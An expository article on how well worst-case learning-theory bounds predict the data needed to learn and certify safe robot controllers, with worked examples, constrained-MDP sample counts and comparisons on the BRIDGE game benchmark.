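# How Well Worst-Case Learning Bounds Have Predicted the Data Needed for Safe Control

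## What a worst-case bound promises and how its prediction can be tested

A learned controller is a program that chooses a machine's next action by a rule fitted to data. Robots use such controllers to grasp and steer. Anyone who wants to rely on one has to decide how much data it needs. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how error falls as data accumulate. Its theorems typically give a worst-case bound, which is a number of samples that is enough for every environment in a specified class, including the hardest.

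Suppose an engineer wants a warehouse robot to learn to carry boxes across a floor. She divides what the robot can sense into 1,000 situations, gives it 10 possible moves, and ends each run after 100 steps. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so no run can score above 100, and she would accept a controller that averages within 5 points of the best possible one. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) puts the best attainable worst-case number of practice runs at SAH³/ε², leaving out constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of situations, A the number of moves, H the number of steps in a run and ε the accepted shortfall. With her numbers, the formula gives 1,000 × 10 × 100³ ÷ 5², or 400 million runs, which would take about 760 years at one minute each.

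The mathematics behind that figure is sound. Whether it predicts anything about her robot is a separate matter, and settling it takes some definitions.

### Policies, PAC guarantees and regret

Theorems of this kind model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (the possible situations), actions, rewards, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after the controller acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state, and its value is the average total reward per run, or episode. In reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a high-value policy by trying actions, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

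A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee has two settings, both chosen by the user. ε (epsilon) is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and δ (delta) is the acceptable probability that an unlucky draw of data spoils the result. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, after a stated number of episodes, called the sample complexity, it returns a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.05, each run of the whole training process would have at least a 95% chance of giving the engineer a controller within 5 points of the optimum. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017), for example, instead bounds the number of episodes, over the learner's whole life, in which its policy falls short by more than ε.

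Regret measures how much value a learner loses while it learns. It is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner used, summed over all episodes. If the learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. For good algorithms, regret grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

Neither regret nor a PAC bound measures safety. Dann and colleagues point out that regret is a sum, so a few severe mistakes can produce the same regret as many trivial ones. In their medical example, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. A PAC algorithm may stop learning once it reaches its target and remain ε/2 below optimal in every later episode. Unless the theorem includes a separate safety constraint, a collision affects either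 one only by reducing reward.

Many theorems bound regret, but engineers ask for sample counts, so the bounds have to be converted. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to run the learner for K episodes and then randomly pick one of the policies it used. The expected shortfall of that policy equals the regret divided by K. A nonnegative quantity exceeds three times its average at most a third of the time, so with probability at least two-thirds the shortfall is no more than three times the regret divided by K. If the regret is at most f·√K, where f depends on the size of the problem, the expected shortfall is at most f/√K, which is below ε once K exceeds (f/ε)².

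*Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that when a regret bound is converted to a PAC guarantee, the average regret must fall below ε times δ for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With √K regret and δ = 0.05, this multiplies the episode count by 400. In a direct PAC analysis, the count typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, which is about 3 here. The conversion alone can therefore make the predicted episode count far too large, whatever the environment.

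### Learning, staying safe and certifying

The figure of 400 million runs is for one task, finding a good policy from scratch. It depends on the size of the environment because the learner may have to try every action in every state.

An engineer who asks how much data she needs may actually be worried about what the robot does while it learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that is unsure how the system will respond, so every action is partly an experiment and any of them may end in catastrophe. More training episodes don't solve this, because the harm may come in the first one. The learner needs enough earlier data or prior knowledge to rule out dangerous actions before trying them. The paper's method keeps a set of models that are all plausible given the data so far, and looks for policies that respect the safety limits under the worst of them.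 The relevant data requirement is the amount needed to narrow the set until some useful policy meets that condition.

Certifying a finished policy is a much smaller statistical task. Because the policy no longer changes, each test run is like a toss of the same biased coin, and only the bias is unknown. The number of runs needed therefore doesn't depend on the number of states. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) stresses that its bounds for robot policies are equally tight whatever the dimension of the robot's state or camera input. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. It needs 45 failure-free episodes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. One failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes, ten failures to 306, and fifty to 1,202. Vincent and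 colleagues report that robotics researchers often evaluate a policy on fewer than 50 runs, which is too few for this guarantee if even one run fails.

The same robot might therefore need hundreds of millions of runs or a few dozen, depending on the requirement. An experiment on certification does not test a theorem about learning. Some projects have all of these requirements at once. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) want safety to hold from learning through to operation, which they say existing approaches inherently struggle to achieve. Their method learns a policy from logged data, without touching the live system, then cautiously adjusts only a limited set of parameters after deployment.

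### Where slack enters a bound

Slack is the gap between the data a bound calls for and the data the learner would have needed. The largest part of it often comes from the worst instance. One such instance is a lock that opens for exactly one sequence of actions and gives no sign when a sequence is partly right. Jin and colleagues describe a version of this problem, traditionally called the "combination lock". In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that when actions have fixed outcomes, for any algorithm there is some environment with A actions and T steps per episode that takes about T × Aᵀ/2 steps to solve. With 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is about 295,000 steps. With 3 actions and 200 steps per episode, it is a 98-digit number. Many real tasks are much less like a lock, since a robot that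 gets halfway to the shelf can usually earn some reward for it, but a theorem about all environments still has to cover the lock.

The proof must also cover many possible errors at once, because a learner estimates something for every state, action and step, and its guarantee may fail if any one estimate is badly off. The standard tool is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several bad events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Each estimate therefore gets only a small share of δ. In the algorithm of Dann and colleagues, this appears as a term ln(18SAH/δ) in the width of every confidence interval. For the warehouse robot, with δ = 0.05, the term is about 19.7, against 5.9 for a single state, action and step, so each estimate needs roughly three times the data. Since bad events overlap, the sum overstates the risk, but the extra data needed is modest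 because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. If a proof has to hold for every candidate policy, the data needed likewise grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Constants get less attention, because theorists mostly care about how a bound grows. Jin and colleagues prove their result for some constant c but give no value for it, so nobody can calculate a number from the theorem. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) keeps the structure of the UCBVI algorithm and tightens only the constants. UCBVI adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions so that the learner will try them. For the simpler form of the bonus, the main term of the regret bound fell tenfold. For the sharper form it fell by a factor of only 1.25, but the measured regret fell by a factor of 1.87. The learner improved because its bonus is taken from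 the proof, and a loose proof makes it explore more than it needs to. The regret bound of a rival algorithm, MVP, grows at the optimal rate for any number of episodes but has much larger constants. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which a swimmer must work upstream, MVP's regret showed no sign of levelling off during the experiment.

Even the tightened bound is far from useful at this scale. One test problem has 3 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode. Each episode is worth at most 10 points, so total regret over a million episodes cannot exceed 10 million points. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.9 billion points, which makes it vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Nearly all of the 2.9 billion comes from a term that barely grows with the number of episodes and that theorists leave out when they quote the rate.

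### A failure rate below 1 in 1,000

The last source of slack is the concentration inequality, the step in a proof that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The choice of inequality can change the bound's prediction five-hundredfold.

The engineer has a finished policy and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it drops the box in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. She runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p = 0.001 or higher, the probability of n straight successes would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. She needs this to be no more than δ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is slightly larger than p, shows that n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p is enough. Since ln 20 is about 3, she needs about 3,000 trials. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives this formula as the zero-error case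 of the exact binomial bound, which it calls "essentially, perfectly tight".

Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any quantity with a fixed range, gives another bound for the same trials. It places the true failure rate at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the observed rate. If no failures are observed, showing that the true rate is at most p = 0.001 takes n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2p²), or about 1.5 million trials.

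| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence with no failures | Trials, exact binomial | Trials, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 150 million |

Both columns are correct. Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the observed rate is zero or one half, but the rate of a rare event varies much less from sample to sample. The variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 here and 0.25 for a fair coin. Ignoring this difference makes the required number of trials grow as 1/p² instead of 1/p, so the excess increases as the safety target gets stricter. The two methods nearly agree when the error rate is well above zero. For 38 errors in 100 trials, Langford gets a range of 0.26 to 0.50 from the Hoeffding-style formula and 0.30 to 0.47 from the exact calculation. *Distribution-Free,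 Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact result for pass-or-fail outcomes. At the rates that road and flight safety demand, even the exact calculation requires so many trials that they become hard to run.

GS and colleagues obtained one tight bound and one loose bound for the same policy, which they ran for 10,000 simulated episodes of a navigation task. The policy failed in 2.87% of episodes, and the exact bound put its true failure rate at no more than 3.28%, which is tight enough to serve as a certificate. Its average reward was 21.7, but Hoeffding's inequality guaranteed only that the true average was at least −278. The inequality has to allow for the whole range of possible rewards, and a margin of 300 points implies an assumed range of about 20,000.

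The 3,000-trial figure holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as later use. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify. Vincent and colleagues list ways testers break these conditions, such as running trials until enough succeed or letting the light change as the sun sets. When GS and colleagues changed the conditions by adding a small amount of random noise to their navigation policy's observations, its failure rate rose from 2.87% to 38.9%.

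A good controller may also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The engineer cannot then keep adding trials until the record looks better. A test that allowed one failure would have had to be planned from the start with about 4,700 trials.

### Size, ranking and scaling

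A bound becomes a prediction when someone reads it as an estimate of how much data a learner will need. Testing that prediction requires measuring how much the learner actually needs. Laidlaw and colleagues use the smallest number of steps after which an algorithm has at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. They estimate this number by running the algorithm several times and taking the median, then compare bounds with the measurements by correlation, tightness and accuracy.

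The **size** test is whether the bound predicts the right amount of data. A bound passes if its ratio to the measured need is near 1. The test can't be applied to a rate without its constants, and strictly speaking that includes the figure of 400 million runs for the warehouse robot.

A bound passes the **ranking** test if it predicts that harder problems need more data. A bound that is always ten thousand times too large can pass, and it would still help an engineer choose between two designs.

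A test of **scaling** checks whether the amount of data needed grows as the formula implies. Under SAH³/ε², halving the accepted shortfall ε should quadruple the data, and doubling the run length H should multiply it by eight. If that holds, an engineer can measure the data needed in a small pilot and extrapolate, even when the theorem's constant is very inaccurate.

A theorem can fail all of these tests and still be true, because it states a sufficient condition. Even if N samples are enough for every problem in a class, ten could be enough for the engineer's problem. The only evidence against the theorem would be a learner that meets every assumption, receives its N samples and still misses the target more often than δ allows. Matching lower bounds don't establish how many samples the engineer needs either, because they show only that some problem in the class needs about N, and hers may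 be a different one.

Scaling can also fail because the worst source of data at 100 examples need not be the worst at 10,000. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories, and their learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples. It notes that a PAC bound captures only the upper envelope of these curves, meaning the highest error at each number of examples across all possible sources of data.

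An invented family of problems shows the effect. Suppose problem k has error (1/k)·e^(−n/k) after n samples, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each problem's error falls exponentially with n. But at any given n, the largest error is about 0.37/n, on problem k = n, so the best possible bound for the whole family falls only as 1/n. Someone with 10,000 samples from problem 100 who trusted the bound would expect to need another 10,000 to halve the error, when about 70 more would be enough.

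*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) still describes the PAC framework as too pessimistic to explain how machine learning performs in practice. Experimental results have been more mixed, even early on. In *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1990) trained neural networks on various simple functions and compared the error with a worst-case bound that falls as 1/m, where m is the number of examples. The error fell exponentially on some functions, far faster than the bound, but on others it fell as 1/m, with a constant factor closely related to the one in the theorem.

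## What the theorems require for learning under safety constraints

A smaller task than the warehouse might have 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 50 steps, with each step worth at most 1 point. If the engineer accepts an average shortfall of 5 points out of 50, the worst-case rate SAH³/ε² gives 100 × 4 × 50³ ÷ 5², or 2 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. This estimate is for finding a good policy with no safety requirement.

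The formula is the product of two factors, S × A × H and (H/ε)². The theorem allows an action's effects to change from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner may need to learn about 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 combinations of state, action and step separately. The second factor, which is 100 here, is roughly the number of samples needed to estimate an average to within ε when single results range from 0 to H. If the environment is known to behave the same way at every step, the worst-case minimum falls by a factor of 50 to SAH²/ε², or 40,000 episodes, as Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues show in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020).

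### A problem that needs that much data

The same paper proves a matching lower bound for the H³ rate. According to Steier, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirmed that the rate is attainable.

The proof of the lower bound constructs the hard problems explicitly. Each episode starts in a waiting state. The learner may stay there for a while, but must eventually enter a branching tree of states, descend to one of its leaves and take one last action. It then lands either in a good state, which gives 1 point per step late in the episode, or in a bad state, which gives none. The two outcomes are equally likely, except that one particular action, taken at one particular leaf and step, raises the chance of reaching the good state. Waiting does not reduce the reward, and the learner gets no information from near misses, since even the right action at the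 right leaf has even odds if taken one step too early.

A version close to the size of the engineer's task has 88 states, of which 64 are leaves. With 4 actions and 25 possible moments to act, there are 6,400 combinations of leaf, action and moment. Suppose the good state gives one point per step for 21 steps, and the winning combination reaches it 75% of the time instead of 50%. A learner that misses that combination loses 5.25 points on average, just over the accepted shortfall. Any learner that must commit to one combination and be right 95% of the time has to try each one about 16 times on average before it can conclude that none stands out, which takes at least 100,000 episodes.

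The plain formula gives 1.76 million for the same problem. Leaving out the constant may therefore make the estimate up to 17 times too large, even for a problem that is actually a worst case. Much less data is enough only if something known about the task rules such problems out.

### Adding a constraint

A constrained MDP has a second score alongside the reward. The learner must find the policy with the highest reward among those whose second score meets a fixed limit. For the robot, the second score could be the number of steps in which it stays a metre away from people, with a required average of 45 out of 50. The limit applies to the policy's average, so individual episodes may fall short of it. If the score counts collisions instead, a limit of 0.001 per episode permits one collision in 1,000 episodes on average.

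Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work out how much such a constraint adds to the data needed. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any requested state and action, and they count requests instead of episodes. Their model has no fixed episode length H. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H, so γ = 0.98 corresponds to 50 steps.

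If the final policy may miss the limit by up to ε, the constraint adds essentially nothing to the amount of data needed. The bound is SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) with or without the constraint, which is 2 million requests with the engineer's numbers. The best earlier bound for methods that learn a model of the environment would have made this figure 100 times larger, because it had an extra factor of S that came from the proof rather than the constraint.

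Meeting the limit exactly is harder, and the bound becomes SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), where ζ (zeta) is the Slater gap, the amount by which the safest possible policy exceeds the limit. To be sure of meeting a limit of 45 despite estimation errors, the learner has to aim for 45 + x. It can do this by using the safest policy a fraction x/ζ of the time, which lowers the reward by at most 50x/ζ points. If ζ = 5, keeping that loss to 5 points or less requires x to be at most 0.5. The learner must therefore estimate the safety score to within 0.5 instead of 5, and this tenfold increase in precision requires a hundred times as much data.

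A strict requirement also shrinks the gap, because no policy can score above 50.

| Required average safety score, out of 50 | Largest possible Slater gap | Simulator requests, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 8 million |
| 45 | 5 | 200 million |
| 49 | 1 | 5 billion |
| 49.5 | 0.5 | 20 billion |

Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case, demanding zero violation unavoidably requires this extra data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same 1/ζ² factor in its upper bound for systems that run indefinitely and aim for a high average reward per step. An engineer therefore benefits from deciding early whether a small, stated violation is tolerable. If it is, she can write a slightly stricter limit into the specification and use the theorem that requires less data, provided that ε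 is small enough for the margin to be acceptable.

### Exploring without breaking the limit

In a simulator, the learner can drive into a shelf without causing damage. On a real floor, the policies used during learning have to be safe, as well as the final one. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies that case for a learner that already has a safe baseline policy, such as the rule-based controller now in service.

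Tabular-SWEET runs only the baseline policy until its model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough. It then considers every policy whose predicted cost, plus a bound on the prediction error, stays within the limit, and runs the one whose outcome is most uncertain. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit. It explores without seeing any reward, and the engineer can later use the data to plan for any reward. The bound contains S² instead of S because the data must work for every possible reward.

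Without a safety constraint, the bound is HS²A/ε² episodes. With a constraint that applies only during exploration, it is (HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²), where Δ is the distance between the cost limit and the cost of the safest policy, and κ (kappa) is a known margin by which the baseline stays under the limit. Huang and colleagues scale all totals to lie between 0 and 1, so a shortfall of 5 points in 50 becomes ε = 0.1. The bound for the engineer's task is then 200 million episodes without the constraint. If the cost limit is 0.3, the safest policy costs 0.1 and the baseline costs 0.2, the bound with the constraint is 10 billion episodes, 50 times as many.

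The phrase "nearly no additional" therefore accurately describes how the bound grows with S, A, H and 1/ε, as long as the margins are treated as constants. The part that depends on κ becomes negligible when ε is much smaller than κ, but the factor 1/Δ² remains. If the later task also has a safety limit, the main term grows by a further factor of the same kind. These are upper bounds, so exploring safely may require less additional data than they imply.

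### Continuous systems

Counting states doesn't work for a car or a robot arm, because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Theorems for such systems instead assume smoothness, meaning that similar states respond similarly to similar actions, so one measurement gives information about nearby states and actions. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. The user chooses a kernel, a function that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and a number B that limits how irregular the true dynamics can be.

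*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) uses the margins of error to decide what the learner may try. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit under every model still compatible with the data, or if it is close enough to such a policy. In each episode, the learner runs the safe policy with the most uncertain outcome, which narrows the margins, so more policies count as safe. After a set number of episodes, the learner pursues reward instead.

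The theorem guarantees safety in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. It also bounds the number of episodes before the policy is within ε of the best one reachable by safe steps. This bound grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length. With T = 50 and ε = 5, T⁶/ε² alone is 625 million, and the bound multiplies this by several other factors.

Yarden As and colleagues never calculate the bound for a task they ran. In simulation, they gave ActSafe ten exploration episodes on each of two standard problems, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. It incurred no safety cost but ended with a lower reward than less cautious methods. The gap between ten episodes and hundreds of millions suggests that the bound is very loose, but doesn't show how loose, because the experimenters chose ten in advance, the tasks had their own scales and lengths, and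 the code replaced the theorem's search over all plausible models with a sampled approximation.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) proves a theorem about that kind of approximation. Its set of plausible models is a finite number of random draws, and the guarantee holds if at least one draw is close to the true model. This takes roughly ln(1/δ) × exp(d(B²/2 + φ)) draws, where d is the number of state variables and φ is a positive term that grows as the definition of "close" becomes stricter. For d = 4, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, that is about 200 million draws even if φ is zero.

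The experiments used 30 draws. The paper describes its requirement as conservative and reports that far fewer draws are enough in practice. The version closest to the theory had no observed violations in five repeat runs on either swing-up task. Five runs without a violation are weak support for a high-probability guarantee, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The draws also use computing time rather than trials on the machine, so the comparison doesn't test the episode bound. That bound contains an unspecified constant, which the proof shows also grows as T⁶. With noise that is not Gaussian (bell-shaped), the growth could become exponential in T.

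Both methods need a good deal of information before the first episode.

| What the user must supply | ActSafe | Sampling-based method |
|---|---|---|
| A safe start | A set of policies known to be safe | A nominal model, and at least one policy that is safe by a margin under every model the prior knowledge allows |
| Regularity of the dynamics | Kernel, bound B, and a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change | Kernel, bound B on the nominal model's error, and limits on how sharply the nominal model and kernel can change |
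| Noise | Gaussian, with known variance | Gaussian, with known variance |
| Scores | Reward and cost functions, their maximum values, and a limit on how sharply the cost can change | Reward and cost functions, and their maximum values |

On hardware, data replaced some of this knowledge. The May 2026 paper includes an experiment with a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a tyre. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving at 60 control steps per second. The learner then completed three runs of 75 episodes each. Its average cost stayed within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyre, and its reward rose above the starting policy's. This version used five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, and the paper states that the theorems do not cover it.

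ActSafe's camera-based simulations had a similar preliminary phase of 200,000 steps, when the learner could break the limit without penalty. These steps should count toward the data that safe learning took, because the later safety record depended on them.

### What an engineer could know in advance

The engineer chooses ε, δ, the episode length, and the safety limit, while the machine's design determines its available actions. She can measure the noise by repeating the same action from the same state. The number of states depends on how finely she divides the sensor readings. A coarser division lowers the bound, but if it groups situations in which the machine behaves differently, the Markov assumption fails and the bound no longer applies.

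Measuring the baseline's margin κ takes few runs. If costs per episode range from 0 to 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 150 runs of the existing controller are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a true average cost more than 0.1 above the observed one. The safest possible policy is at least as safe as the baseline, so the Slater gap ζ is at least κ, and κ can replace ζ in the formula to give a valid, though larger, sample count. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ directly to within a factor of 2, but the number of requests grows as 1/ζ². On the engineer's task, that is 2 million for a gap of 5 and 50 million for a gap of 1.

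The bound B is the hardest to establish. Data alone cannot confirm a value for it, because any finite set of measurements is compatible with a sudden change between them, such as one caused by a wet patch on the floor. The value has to come from physics, experience with similar machines or a trusted simulator. If the engineer sets B too low, the margins of error are too narrow, and the algorithm may classify a dangerous policy as safe in the first episode. This is worse than a mistake about ζ in a sample-size calculation, which makes her plan for too few samples.

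## Bounds computed exactly on benchmark environments

Checking a sample-size bound against a real robot requires knowing how many states the robot's task has, and for most robots that number is unknown. Video games are easier to study because researchers can save a simulator's state, try an action, record the result, then go back and try another. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for 155 benchmark tasks, calculated five sample-size bounds for each, and compared the bounds with the number of steps that two widely used learning algorithms took.

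### Listing every state of a game

The BRIDGE dataset has 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (games whose levels a program generates) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava). The tasks offer 3 to 18 actions, last 10 to 200 steps and have from tens to tens of millions of states. All of them are deterministic, so an action taken in a given state always has the same result. A fixed list of actions is therefore enough to play perfectly.

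To build the tables, a program kept a queue of states, beginning with the start of the game. It took a state from the queue, set the simulator to it, tried an action it had not yet tried there, and stored the reward and the next state. In Pong it recorded more than 20,000 state-action pairs per second on 64 processor cores. Memory was a harder problem, since one Atari state takes 10 to 12 kilobytes and 100 million of them would fill more than a terabyte. Laidlaw and colleagues compressed the states and merged those with the same screen, rewards and successors. The slowest tasks took about five days to build and analyse.

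The games also had to be shortened. In most of the Atari tasks, the player acts only twice a second, and the task ends at the first lost life or after at most 200 actions. Atari and Procgen tasks with more than 100 million states were left out.

With a complete table, the researchers could compute the best possible score by working backwards from the last step, so they could tell exactly when a learner had found an optimal policy.

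### Five bounds against the steps PPO took

Both learners use neural networks and explore largely at random. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts a policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Each had 5 million steps per task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two settings of each learner's most sensitive parameter and ran each setting five times. They took the median number of steps needed to reach the best score and kept the better setting. PPO solved 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN solved 117.

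The bounds use different information about a task. As before, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps in an episode.

- The worst-case bound uses only A and T, and allows for a combination lock.
- The covering length, L, is the number of episodes of random play needed for an even chance of having tried every action in every state.
- The planning window, W, is how many steps ahead a player must look to find the best action if it ignores all later rewards.
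- The bound for optimistic exploration comes from R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes every untried action earns the highest possible reward. It follows the plan that looks best under that assumption. Each episode either tries something new or is already optimal, so S × A episodes are enough.
- The effective horizon, H, is the researchers' own measure. (In this section H does not mean the length of an episode.)

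The table compares each bound with PPO's results. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound and the observed number of steps differ, in either direction. A rank correlation of 1 means the bound ranks the tasks correctly by difficulty, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the real one. These two columns cover only the tasks that PPO solved. The last column gives the share of all 155 tasks for which the bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds within 5 million steps.

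| Bound | Formula | Typical error | Rank correlation | Success predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | T × Aᵀ/2 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.24 | 63% |
| Covering length | T × L | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 0.35 | 72% |
| Planning window | T² × Aᵂ | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 0.69 | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration | S × A × T | 20 | 0.26 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | T² × Aᴴ | 31 | 0.81 | 86% |

The worst-case bound is typically 72 billion times too large, and it also ranks the tasks poorly. Its 63% in the last column is only two points above the 61% from always predicting success. All the percentages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each bound's cut-off between "solvable" and "unsolvable" to fit these same tasks.

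The bound for optimistic exploration comes closest to the number of steps actually needed, but it ranks tasks by difficulty almost as badly as the worst-case bound. For example, two MiniGrid tasks each have 85 states, 6 actions and 100 steps, so any formula that uses only these counts gives both the same value (S × A × T is 51,000). PPO took 542,000 steps to solve the task where walls block the way to the goal. It failed to solve the other task, where the obstacles are lava that ends the episode on contact, in 5 million steps. The bound based on the effective horizon is far too high for both, at 2.5 billion steps for the walls and 1.2 trillion for the lava, but it correctly ranks the lava task as harder.

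PPO also needed ten times more steps on the wall task than S × A × T. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about R-MAX. R-MAX seeks out untried actions, whereas PPO tries them by chance. An engineer who treated the typical error of 20 as a safety margin and planned for S × A × T steps with PPO would have run out of data on this task. None of the five formulas is a guarantee for PPO or DQN, so the comparison tests whether they are useful forecasts for the algorithms people use, not whether the theorems are correct.

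For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues also used the number of steps DQN needed to predict how many PPO needed. The rank correlation was 0.77, and the typical error was a factor of 2.3. The effective horizon ranks tasks for PPO about as well as a real DQN run does, but it predicts the number of steps much less accurately. The pattern was similar when predicting the steps DQN needed. The effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.74 and a typical error of a factor of 67, compared with 0.31 and a factor of 31 for optimistic exploration.

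### The effective horizon, step by step

The measure came from a surprising pattern in the tables. In 104 of the 155 tasks, a player can act optimally by choosing, at every step, the action that would give the highest average score if all later actions were random. This strategy is optimal in 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO solved, but in only 24 of the 60 that it didn't.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which has two settings, k and m.

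1. At the start of the game, list every possible sequence of k actions. There are Aᵏ of them.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with it and continue at random to the end. Average the total reward.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average, and fix its first action permanently.
4. Replay the fixed action, then repeat the procedure for the second step of the game, and so on until all T actions are fixed.

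GORP runs for T rounds. In each round it tries Aᵏ action sequences, with m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode, so it takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. Since m = A^(log_A(m)), this total equals T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. It replaces T in the exponent of the worst-case bound, so GORP needs far fewer steps than that bound if H is much smaller than T.

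The number of random episodes GORP needs grows roughly as one over the square of the gap between the average scores of the two best actions. In a combination lock, a random player who gets the first digit right still almost never opens the lock, so the gap is tiny and H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a point immediately, H stays small. It also stays small if the game awards all those points at the end, because the random episodes run to the end and so include them. The planning window excludes rewards beyond its limit, so by that measure the game with delayed points is as hard as a lock.

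### Freeway

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road and scores a point for each crossing. The 50-step version has 3 actions and about 34,000 states. A perfect player makes six crossings, while a random player averages 0.14. Even so, at every step, the action with the highest average score when all later moves are random is an optimal one.

The worst-case bound for this task is 50 × 3⁵⁰ ÷ 2, or about 10²⁵ steps. PPO solved it in 329,000 steps and DQN in 40,000.

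Laidlaw and colleagues first use a general theorem to show that H is at most 10.2. With k = 1, this allows about 24,500 random episodes per action at each step. More careful inequalities lower the limit on H to 8.1, which allows about 2,400 episodes and reduces the bound to 18 million steps. GORP needed 5.35 million steps, or roughly 700 episodes per action. Most of the remaining gap between the bound and PPO therefore comes from GORP learning more slowly than PPO, and the proof adds only a factor of about three.

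The dataset includes Freeway at several lengths, so it also gives a small test of scaling.

| Steps per episode | Steps PPO needed | Optimistic exploration | Effective horizon | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 5,940 | 11,100 | 295,000 |
| 30 | 150,000 | 921,000 | 4.9 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 50 | 329,000 | 5.1 million | 18 million | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 70 | 1.14 million | 15 million | 111 million | 8.8 × 10³⁴ |
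| 100 | over 5 million | 45 million | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 200 | over 5 million | 380 million | 2.0 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10⁹⁷ |

Between 10 and 70 steps, the data PPO needed grew about 570-fold. The bound for optimistic exploration, which counts states, grew about 2,500-fold, the effective-horizon bound about 10,000-fold, and the worst-case bound by a factor of about 10²⁹. Within this family of similar tasks, the state-counting bound therefore extrapolated better than the effective-horizon bound, despite ranking poorly across different games.

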